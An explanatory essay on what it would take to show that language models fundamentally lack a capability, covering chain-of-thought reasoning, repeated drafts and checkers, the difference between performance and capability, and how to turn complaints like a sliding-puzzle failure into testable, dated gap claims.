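# What Would Count as a Fundamental Gap in What Language Models Can Do

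## Language models, step-by-step reasoning and repeated drafts

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, usually after further training in following instructions and solving problems. Critics often say that these systems lack something essential. Two such statements, side by side:

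- It does not really understand.
- In October 2026 the language model Gemma-4-E2B, with room for at most ten tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer, gets fewer than one in twenty products of two three-digit numbers right.

The statement about multiplication specifies a system, a task, a limit on the answer, a success rate and a date, so anyone who downloads the model can run a test that could prove it false. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) confirmed it in *Close enough?*, where the model got 2.6% of 3,000 such products right. Qwen3.5-2B, a model of similar size, got 26.5% of the same products right, so the statement doesn't apply to small language models in general, let alone all language models. The complaint about understanding may well be more important, but it comes with no test, so a critic could repeat it unchanged even if the model passed every arithmetic exam.

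Complaints of this sort are older than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, collected them under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". They grant that machines can do many things but insist that nobody will ever make one do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience or using words properly. Turing dealt separately with Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine originates nothing. He noted that people usually offer no support for claims that a machine will never do X. He guessed that people see thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and useless outside one narrow purpose, and conclude, mostly without noticing, that machines have to be like that. He thought this a hasty induction. He traced many of the limits to the small storage capacity of the machines of his day, and argued that saying a machine cannot have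 much diversity of behaviour is only a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity.

He also suspected that many of these claims were really about consciousness. Explaining how a machine could do X makes little impression on a critic who means that, because any method a machine can follow seems "rather base". A high success rate can persuade someone who has only generalised too quickly from the machines they have seen, but it won't persuade someone whose objection is about consciousness.

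### One token at a time

Because of how language models produce text, the scarce resource in arguments about them is often computation, meaning how much work a model can do before it has to answer.

A model reads and writes tokens, and numbers are split into tokens too. Bolton and colleagues point out that Llama 3, a model from Meta, treats a whole number of up to three digits as one token, while the Qwen models make each digit its own token, so 4898 is four tokens for Qwen. The network turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, sends these through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One such run is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The surrounding software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a token that marks the end.

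A forward pass does not run longer for a harder question, because engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models, of which the smallest has 28 layers and the largest 64. The text goes through each layer once whether the next token completes "2 + 2 =" or "62 × 79 =". The total amount of arithmetic rises gradually as the text gets longer, because the layers use all the earlier tokens, but the number of operations that can follow one another, each using the result of the one before, stays fixed. A long calculation needs many such successive operations, and theorists have proved limits on what a fixed stack of layers can do, as in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026). Some newer designs loosen the constraint. The looped models in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) apply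 the same block of layers several times per token, so the number of loops sets the amount of computation.

After a forward pass produces probabilities for the next token, one token must still be chosen. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes the two usual rules: take the most probable token, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The random draw is called sampling, and a setting called "temperature" controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. A single different token near the start can make two answers diverge, since every later forward pass takes that token as input. A draft is one complete answer, generated independently of the others.

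*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of how much drafts can differ. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's model PaLM always took the most probable token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and gave the wrong answer, 40. Two drafts written with randomly sampled tokens both reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

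### Writing the steps down

Because the model reads its own output back, it can use the text to hold intermediate results that it could not work out in a single forward pass. In step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes these steps before it gives the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed the effect with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model had to answer directly, it gave 27. With worked examples in the prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

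Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens help only by allowing more forward passes. They had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed before answering each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It solved 6.4% of the problems this way, compared with 6.5% when it answered immediately and 14.3% when it wrote real steps. So for this model, at least, the benefit came from what the steps contained. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either.

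The gain is much larger in more recent models. Kurtulush gave three open models 800 problems from GSM8K. The models solved between 14% and 40% when limited to 32 tokens for the answer, and between 74% and 94% when they wrote out their steps. A 32-token answer still takes up to 32 forward passes, but the limit removes the room to write down intermediate results and use them. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, written steps added less than five percentage points. On a programming test, they lowered the smallest model's score by 29 points.

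In 2022 a user had to ask a model for the steps, either by giving worked examples or by adding a sentence such as "Please explain the answer with the reasoning" (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Such a request makes an explanation the likely continuation of the text, and the model writes it by ordinary next-token prediction, without any new machinery.

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason this way at length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which introduced o1, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. In a common version of this training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Developers don't need to write out solutions as long as the program can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Willison's *Notes on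 OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's finding that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking before the answer. Models trained this way write out their reasoning unprompted, so anyone who wants to know how they answer quickly has to switch the reasoning off or cut it short.

### Checkers and harnesses

Generating several drafts is of little use without a way to tell which one is right. The method used to pick a draft is called the checker. It can be a set of tests for a computer program, software that verifies every line of a formal proof, a second model that scores drafts, or a vote among the final answers. Some checkers are far more trustworthy than others. A proof checker accepts a draft because the proof is valid, whereas a vote shows only that several drafts agree.

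Repeated drafting also needs software to request the drafts, collect the answers and count them. This software, called the harness, controls what the model sees, what it may remember and which tools it can use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a language model plus a harness. In that account, the harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task, and it can repeat this cycle many times without human intervention.

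A harness can be as simple as a short Python program. Wei and colleagues wrote one that recalculated the equations in a model's written steps and used the corrected results in later steps. It raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 14.3% to 17.8%. The remaining errors evidently came from setting up the problem incorrectly or leaving out a step, which a calculator can't fix.

### 62 × 79, three ways

Take 62 × 79, which is 4898.

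Suppose first that the model has to answer "62 × 79 =" at once, with room for little more than the number. If it writes one digit at a time, it has to produce the leading 4 before it has written down any partial products or carries, so it has to work those out inside its layers. Bolton and colleagues tested models this way on all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and Gemma-4-E2B got 40% right. The wrong answers are often near misses, so the network has plainly computed something about the product, though not all of it. Across the whole test, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, and when its tens digit was wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time. For 62 × 79, which is 4898, a typical wrong answer would be more like 4878 than 312.

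*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows the open model Qwen3-8B working through the same problem step by step after seeing one worked example of long multiplication. The model got the harder part right, writing 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but then added these to get 4858 instead of 4898. Because the steps are written out, a reader can see exactly where the error occurred, which isn't possible when a model gives a wrong answer in one go. After a round of reinforcement learning, the same model wrote the same partial products and the correct sum. The calculator program of Wei and colleagues would also have fixed this error, without any training.

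In the last setting, suppose the model writes ten step-by-step drafts, sampling its tokens at random. In this invented example, five drafts end in 4898, two in 4858, and one each in 4798, 4888 and 5898. The harness counts the final answers and returns the most common one, 4898, which is correct though it has only half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can succeed even when the model is right only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are spread across different numbers.

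If the model tends to make the same mistake in the addition, six of the ten drafts might give 4858, and the vote would then return 4858. Using a hundred drafts would make that outcome more certain, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect for small models on hard science questions. A checker that redid the addition would do better, since it could pick out the correct answer, 4898, even if only one draft contained it. If no draft contained it, even a perfect checker could not select it, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) finds that missing correct answers do limit what choosing among drafts can achieve.

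The effect of the setting is clearest when the same model is tested in different ways without retraining. The largest version of PaLM solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems when Wei and colleagues had it answer directly, and 56.9% when it wrote out its steps. Wang and colleagues then reached 74.4% by taking a vote over forty drafts, and noted that five or ten drafts are usually enough for most of the gain. A critic who wrote in 2022 that PaLM fails four out of five grade-school word problems would have been right about its direct answers but wrong about its performance when it wrote out its steps and took a vote, which cut failures to about one in four.

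## What it means for a model to lack a capability

Each of PaLM's three scores on the same word problems is a performance, meaning what a system did on one test under one set-up. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. Researchers can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from performances, and they can draw the wrong conclusion from high scores as well as low ones.

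In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the verb "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the underlying knowledge. Critics have since used the distinction to argue that language models capture only patterns of usage. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this argument premature.

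Firestone uses it the other way round, to ask whether a machine that fails at a task really lacks the capability. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced the same question. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping probably comes from poor motor control. Sometimes the failure remains even after researchers work around a physical limit. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

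Firestone argues that comparisons of humans and machines should make the same kind of allowance for the limits of each. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or fit the task to each. For example, image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". They have to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer "stripes over a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, their choices matched the machine's more often than chance.

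### Capability as success when trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, reject the definition that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds in at least one set-up, though they think most practitioners assume something like it. Under this definition, a model would count as able to add even if it scored 100% only by copying answers included in every prompt.

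On one account, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across many questions when it "tries" to do X. A model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. The term does not imply that models have intentions.

Their behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task is that its output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57 by adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question fails the first check. A model that got 57 by picking a random number between 50 and 60 will probably fail the second. A wrong output that passes both checks counts as a failed attempt. The near misses that small models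 produce at multiplication are probably failed attempts, because they closely follow the size of the true product.

An evaluator can measure a capability by discarding the outputs that aren't attempts and calculating the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and gets 18 of the other 20 right. Its performance is 18%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. That 90% may be too high an estimate for all 100 questions, because the 20 it attempted may have been the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

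The definition also separates interventions that are easy to confuse. Under this definition, worked examples in a prompt mostly get the model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it attempt them less often. The model may still be able to carry them out, and some prompts get it to do so.

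The words "some set of conditions" create a difficulty, because one working set-up is enough to establish a capability, but no finite number of failed set-ups can rule one out. In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, evaluators try several sets of conditions and conclude that the model is unable if none works. Strictly, this shows only that the model is unable under those conditions. So anyone who says that a model lacks a capability has to say which conditions the claim covers.

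Harding and Sharadin also count only the network as the model, and treat the prompt, the rule for choosing tokens and the surrounding software as conditions. When that software becomes elaborate, they prefer to call the whole system a new model. The distinction matters in practice because one model has received two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games, when run with different surrounding software.

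### From failure to inability

"It failed, so it can't do it" sounds like a single step, but it needs all of these premises:

1. The system failed on enough questions to rule out bad luck.
2. The questions and the marking measure the capability in dispute.
3. The outputs were attempts at the task.
4. No auxiliary factor, meaning an obstacle unrelated to the capability, caused the failures.
5. No other set-up covered by the claim would have done much better.

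A low score on a large test rules out bad luck but few other explanations. The marking itself may be faulty. Harding and Sharadin cite a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse between updates because it had started to format its code differently and the marking could not handle the change.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) concentrates on auxiliary factors. It defines anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without good reason. One form, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that failure on a test always shows a missing capability. The paper points out that researchers regularly ask whether a model's success is genuine but much more rarely ask the same about its failures.

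An unfair comparison can make a model seem to lack a capability it has. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen reran the test with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

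*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) measured the effect of question format by testing the same skill in a more demanding and a less demanding way, on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, the more demanding version showed the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct, 1 or 2. The less demanding version asked no question and counted a success if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

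Reading off the probabilities generally gave better results. When asked the question explicitly, the Pythia and OLMo models did not score appreciably above the 50% expected from guessing. Across the 13 models, the gap between the two methods narrowed as model size increased. This narrowing was statistically significant for grammar (p = 0.046), predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005) and completing patterns of digits (p = 0.009). Hu and Frank also tested ten saved versions of one OLMo model from different points in its training on the word and digit tasks, and the less demanding method showed good performance earlier. A researcher who relied on explicit questions would therefore have overestimated how late in training these skills appear, or how large a model they require.

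Making a test less demanding can also give a model too much credit. In another of their tasks, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the easier version, a model passed an item if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models leaned slightly towards the right answers but much more strongly towards odd answers that were neither, so passing is weak evidence that they had overcome a tempting intuition. This was also the only task where the interaction with model size was not significant.

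Millière and Rathkopf describe two other kinds of auxiliary factor. One is too little computation when the model answers. Their example is Huginn, an experimental model that can refine its internal state a variable number of times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, somebody making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement, Huginn gave "jars" the higher probability. After more rounds, it favored "glow sticks", the correct answer. The question was the same throughout, so only the extra computation can explain the change.

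The other kind is interference inside the network. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks learning modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A network could already contain a general method and still give wrong answers to new problems, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Further training removed these memorised answers.

Explaining a model's failures by auxiliary factors is problematic because a defender can always suggest another one. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that scores dropped when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, a separate skill from analogy that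 models perform badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. Their criterion is whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes, which is hard to determine without looking inside the network.

A more practical check is to do the disputed step for the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, formalises this. It defines the capability on a task X as

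Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(prerequisites = a)),

the probability of success on X when the experimenter fixes the results of the earlier steps that X depends on. The experimenter can leave the model to work these out (natural capability), supply correct results (intrinsic capability) or supply false ones (resilience capability). Applied to the shuffled alphabet, this would mean giving the model the position of every letter. If it then solved the puzzles, counting was the obstacle. If it still failed, counting alone could not be the excuse.

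Some failures survive this kind of scrutiny, though they may support less than their discoverers think. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone finds no unfairness in the comparison that would explain the gap. People and networks had the same answer options, sharper eyesight doesn't account for the difference, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. But Kim and colleagues took the result as evidence of a "fundamental inability" in all feedforward networks, those in which signals travel only from input to output. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, then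 found that visual reasoning of this sort might not need feedback. It is much safer to conclude that these nine networks failed with one kind of training than that all feedforward networks share the limit.

### From success to capability

A good score is open to the same sort of doubt. Harding and Sharadin report two cases. GPT-4 did well on a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, but Kıcıman and colleagues showed that it had largely memorised the set. BERT, an earlier language model, did well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues traced much of that success to shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share all their words, but neither follows from the other. BERT did worse when McCoy and colleagues tested it on examples built to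 defeat the shortcut.

New questions expose both problems if they differ enough from those in the training data. Harding and Sharadin concede that nobody knows how much an evaluator must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping.

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) describe a different problem, which they call "Potemkin understanding". A model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, for instance by explaining a rhyme scheme but failing to complete a verse that follows it. Examiners can test people with a few questions because someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually recognise one. If that link doesn't hold for a model, a correct definition is evidence of little more than the ability to give definitions. The failed verse still needs the same scrutiny as any other failure, because rhyme depends on sound and a model that reads tokens has to infer from text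 how words sound.

Researchers can also look inside the network for the reason a model succeeds. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) proposes altering the network's internal representation of one property at a time and watching the output. In "the chickens cross the road", the form of the verb depends on whether the subject is plural. Altering the representation of number should therefore change the verb, but altering an irrelevant property should not. The paper's competence score, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the model's answers under such changes match those of an ideal speaker.

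Dismissing a model's success because its method is unfamiliar is a mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the other form of anthropocentric bias in their account. A network that uses a general procedure for addition can add even if no human uses that procedure, but they argue that a network with a giant table of memorised sums cannot, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table. How much this limit matters depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin allow that someone who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could fairly claim to be able to spot forgeries. By the same reasoning, a complete table of the 8,100 products of two-digit numbers would be enough for multiplying two-digit numbers, but not for multiplication in general.

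### Retraining, paper and prompts

If a model fails at two-digit multiplication until it is retrained on worked examples, the number of examples helps determine whether the retraining revealed a capability or installed one. A set of 100 examples covers just over 1% of the possible problems. If the model then gets most of the others right, the examples can't have supplied those answers, and much of the skill must have come from earlier training. The case would be stronger if an untrained network of the same design still failed after training on the same 100 examples. With 100,000 randomly chosen examples, each problem would appear about twelve times on average. The model could have learned the whole multiplication table during retraining, so its success on those problems would be almost no evidence of what it could do before.

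No particular number of training examples separates revealing a capability the model already had from giving it a new one. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained network as a new model, but accept that success after very little retraining is indirect evidence about the old one. They suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by how much computation the retraining takes. That seems more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because other people can check a finding such as "works after 100 examples".

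Success after extensive retraining shows that a model's design can learn a task, but it is weak evidence that the original model could already do it. Firestone discusses image networks that labeled a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images in which texture gave no clue to the object, and these networks used shape instead. Firestone takes this to mean that such networks could always have used shape. But the retrained networks learned to do so from a whole new training set, so the original ones may have lacked the capability.

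Retraining can also hide a skill. Models trained not to write hate speech can usually still write it, and a little more training brings the behavior back. Harding and Sharadin admit that their definition struggles with an imaginary model whose training worked so well that no prompt could get it to try. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of that model, yet most people would say it had lost the capability. They suggest that the definition could also require the model to have a reasonable probability of producing the attempt.

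Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who fails a problem in their head but solves it as soon as they get pen and paper. They count the missing paper as an auxiliary factor, which is right if the question is whether the student can multiply. If the question is whether the student can do mental arithmetic, the test has to exclude paper. Similarly, if a model needs to write out its steps, it is true both that it can multiply with written steps and that it can't without them. A calculator is different from paper because it does some of the arithmetic, whereas paper only stores what the student has worked out. A model that writes its own steps still does all the arithmetic.

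Lastly, a model may be able to produce something but never do so unless asked. For *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None resolved its problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without a cause. When asked for examples of such solutions in a separate trial, the models gave them in 75 of 90 attempts. The study is small, and Shigemura labelled all 300 texts alone. Listing examples of miracles is also easier than building a story around one, so asking for such a story would have been a closer test.

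Still, the models clearly had the material for a supernatural ending and didn't use it. One good prompt could refute the claim that they can't come up with such an ending, but a prompt that asks for one can't show whether they ever choose it on their own.

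## Turning a complaint into a checkable claim

Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, collected simple tasks that leading language models of the time got wrong. Many were, in his view, things a schoolchild could do. He concluded that the models lacked some core competence for dealing with new problems. His first example was a sliding puzzle. Pieces move one square up, down or sideways into a gap, and the model has to get from the first board to the second in as few moves as possible:

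```
Start                     Target
Sun    Leaf    -          Snake  Star   Flower
Bell   Snake   Star       -      Sun    -
-      Flower  -          Leaf   -      Bell
```

The minimum is 15 moves. A 15-move solution exists, and no shorter one can work because the six pieces have to travel a total of 15 squares and each move brings one piece at most one square closer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included several claims to have checked its solution, yet pieces vanished from its board and came back. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally, which is illegal. GPT-4.5 also gave a minimum of 30 moves. That can't be right, because every legal move changes the total remaining distance by exactly one, and a distance that starts at 15 can only reach zero in an odd number of moves.

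These failures are striking, but the conclusion goes far beyond them. It is easier to see what would count against that conclusion if we rewrite it as a gap claim, a statement that a given kind of system cannot do a given kind of task within a given budget.

### From one puzzle to a gap claim

A claim about a gap has to name the system that has it. Sotala tested five models on the puzzle and drew a conclusion about the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. A failure by Grok 3 is direct evidence about Grok 3 but much weaker evidence about transformers in general.

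A checkable claim also needs a population of tasks, because one board may be unusually hard or unusually unlucky. Six pieces and three gaps allow 60,480 different boards. A program can start from any target, list every board and find the length of its shortest solution. An experimenter could then draw boards at random for each length from 3 to 15 moves. The draw should be random because a collected list of failures doesn't show how often the model fails. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) makes random sampling one of three requirements for a fair test of whether models can learn from a prompt. The other two are that the task should be a language task within the model's reach and that it should not depend on a sophisticated model of the world. The sliding puzzle may fail the last requirement. One reader of Sotala's post suspected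 that people find the puzzle easy because they have spent their lives among objects that can't occupy the same place.

The budget is how much reasoning, how many drafts, and what tools, memory and retraining the critic allows the model. It matters a lot here. Readers reported that o1 and o3 solved the same puzzle by writing a short search program and running it.

It can be hard to decide what counts as success. Sotala asked for the shortest solution, and a reader objected that an average person wouldn't know whether a solution was the shortest. Sotala agreed, but replied that nobody needs mathematics to notice an illegal move once someone points it out. Reaching the target legally, reaching it in the fewest moves and recognising an illegal move are separate skills, and a model could have one without the others, so each needs its own threshold. Khoja gives a good example of how to set a threshold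 in *AI and Its Consequences*, in a forecast about an AI system that enforces the touch-move rule in chess, under which a player who touches a piece has to move it. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, justify its decision reasonably in more than 90% of ambiguous cases, and be about as reliable as a careful human who knows the rules.

That last condition is a comparison group, and a critic has to say what aids its members may use. One reader solved Sotala's puzzle in writing, without drawing pictures or copying and pasting. The reader kept losing track of the board and reached the right answer, but was only 80% confident in it. Another reader thought even this comparison was unfair to the model, because a person looking at a screen sees rows and columns while a model receives one long line of tokens. People have limits too. Egg Syntax (2024), in *LLM Generality is a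 Timeline Crux*, mentions seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which is easy to define but hardly anyone could play in their head.

Finally, a claim about a gap should include a date. OpenAI released o4-mini shortly after the post appeared, and a reader found that it answered correctly on the first attempt, probably by running a search program.

With the parts in place, the claim fits in one line:

for every method u that uses S within B: P(u solves x) < θ, while P(h solves x) > θ′

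Here S is the system, B the budget, x a task drawn at random from the population D, and h a person drawn at random from the comparison group H. With invented numbers, a claim about the puzzle might read: "In April 2025, with any prompt, 20,000 tokens of reasoning, one draft and no code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finds the shortest solution for fewer than half of the boards that need 15 moves, whereas adults with pen, paper and half an hour find it for more than 80%."

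A single prompt that gets the model to 50% or more refutes the claim, even if a thousand other prompts fail. One solved puzzle is not enough, because the claim is about a rate. If the model solves 40 of 50 randomly drawn boards with one prompt, its true rate with that prompt very probably lies between 67% and 89%, and the claim is false. The tester has to settle on the prompt before drawing the boards, because a prompt written afterward could contain the answers. A tester who tries many prompts and keeps the best one also needs fresh boards for the final count, because that prompt may have scored well by luck. The claim is also false if the adults solve only 60% of the boards.

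Failures alone can't prove this claim, or any claim that a capability is missing. A long and varied run of failures makes the claim more believable, but only a proof that covers every method could establish it.

### Seven meanings of "fundamental"

When critics call a failure fundamental, they mean that it won't go away easily, and they rarely say what they have in mind as the easy way. There are at least seven possibilities, each allowing more than the one before:

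1. The model fails however the user words the task.
2. It still fails when it writes out its reasoning step by step.
3. It still fails when it writes many drafts and a checker picks the best.
4. It still fails with tools, such as a programming language, and with notes that it can store and reread.
5. It still fails after retraining.
6. Larger models fail too.
7. Every possible model of the same architecture fails.

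Each of these claims includes the ones before it. A critic who makes the fifth claim also makes the first four, since retraining is added to everything they allow. A success with step-by-step reasoning refutes the second claim and every later one, but does not refute the first, which is about wording. The strongest claims are therefore the easiest to refute and the hardest to support, so a critic must say which one they are making.

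People have generalized directly from one model's failures to all language models. Egg Syntax recalls that as late as 2020 some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Their evidence was five responses from GPT-2, so a claim about GPT-2 alone would have been reasonable.

On the fifth rung, it matters a lot whether a model is retrained on the test's own kind of question or on something else. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025) revisits tasks that critics had used to argue that language models are not abstract reasoners. The models did badly without any preparation, but adjusting only the small share of their parameters that encode the input was enough for near-perfect scores. The gain did not always carry over to other datasets. These results refute a fifth-rung claim about each particular dataset, but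 not the claim that no amount of training on one set of puzzles yields a skill that works on the rest, which is probably closer to what the critics meant. To make that claim, they would have to write the restriction on training data into the budget.

Tests can't support the strongest kind of claim, one about every model of an architecture, because it covers models that nobody has built. Only a theorem can support such a claim, and only under the theorem's assumptions.

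Sotala makes only a modest claim about the puzzle itself, since he is certain that models would have no difficulty with it after some training. But his general conclusion is near the sixth rung. He thought that making models larger had stopped improving their ability to generalise, and said he would change his mind if the improvement resumed.

### The puzzle under different budgets

Varying the length of the solution is the easiest way to find out what kind of failure the puzzle reveals. Egg Syntax reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that many failures at long tasks come from unreliability. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes n steps with probability 0.95ⁿ. That gives 86% for 3 moves, 63% for 9 and 46% for 15. Such a model would fail Sotala's puzzle more often than not, even though its only weakness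 is accuracy.

Suppose an experimenter runs a model on boards of each length, in text only and with written steps. The possible results point to different causes:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Failure even on boards that need 3 moves | The model can't keep track of the board, or can't read it from text. Showing it the updated board after every move would test this. |
| A steady decline, close to 0.95ⁿ | Occasional slips. Larger models or a program that rejects illegal moves should help. |
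| Near-perfect results up to some length, then a collapse | A limit on search or on the length of the reasoning. Allowing more tokens would separate the two. |
| Legal solutions at every length, but rarely the shortest | The model can move pieces but doesn't search systematically. |
| Success only when it may write code | The model knows a method that it can't carry out by hand. |

Petty and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a task in this way, using grammars that define which strings of symbols are allowed. Most models they tested did well on small grammars and short strings, but every model, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, fell to nearly chance on the larger grammars. The written reasoning didn't grow as much as the correct method required, and in many cases the models relied more and more on faulty shortcuts. So the models understood the task but stopped following the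 right procedure when it became long. This finding is far more informative than a single low score. The models were from 2025, and the result may not hold for later ones.

Some results already exist for one sliding-puzzle board. When Sotala asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in general terms how to find the shortest solution, it named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the board, it wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. A fourth-rung claim about this board is therefore false even for the model that had made pieces vanish. The tool does have to run, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search in detail without executing it and wrongly answered 23.

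Sotala saw the episode with Claude as a different kind of failure. The model could use the method but didn't until he steered it there. The complaint is reasonable, but it needs a different gap claim, one whose budget allows only a plain request with no hints. A clever prompt can't refute that claim, because clever prompts are outside the budget.

### Tests that everyone has seen

Sotala wrote that later success on his listed tasks would be "zero evidence" that models could reach general intelligence. Yet he took the failures as strong evidence that they couldn't. Probability theory doesn't allow this combination for one and the same test. If G is the hypothesis that models lack the general competence, then

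P(G) = P(G | pass) × P(pass) + P(G | fail) × P(fail).

The present probability of G is an average of its probabilities after a pass and after a failure, so if a failure would raise it, a pass must lower it.

His position is consistent only because publishing the tasks changes the test. Models from April 2025 had presumably not trained on this puzzle, but later models might have, and a model that had would probably pass whether or not G is true. The remedy is to test later models on new tasks of the same sort, written after their training or generated at random. Egg Syntax recommended randomised tests in a comment on the post, but warned that nobody has a principled way to decide which tasks are new to a model trained on a large share of human knowledge.

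Sotala predicted that models would learn the listed tasks but still show puzzling deficiencies in others. That is almost impossible to refute, because every system and every person has some puzzling deficiency. To be checkable, the prediction needs to specify a failure rate, for example that models released in 2027 will fail at least 30% of short tasks that people write after the release and that nine out of ten adults can do.

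One forecast of this kind has already failed, by the forecaster's own judgment. In 2023 Jessica Taylor picked a prompt that models got wrong, which asked for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She wouldn't have been surprised to see models solve that exact prompt by 2025, but thought that something nearby and easy for humans would probably remain unsolved. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor scored this false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. What counts as "something nearby" is largely a matter of judgment, though, and a stricter critic could have kept looking for a prompt that models still failed.

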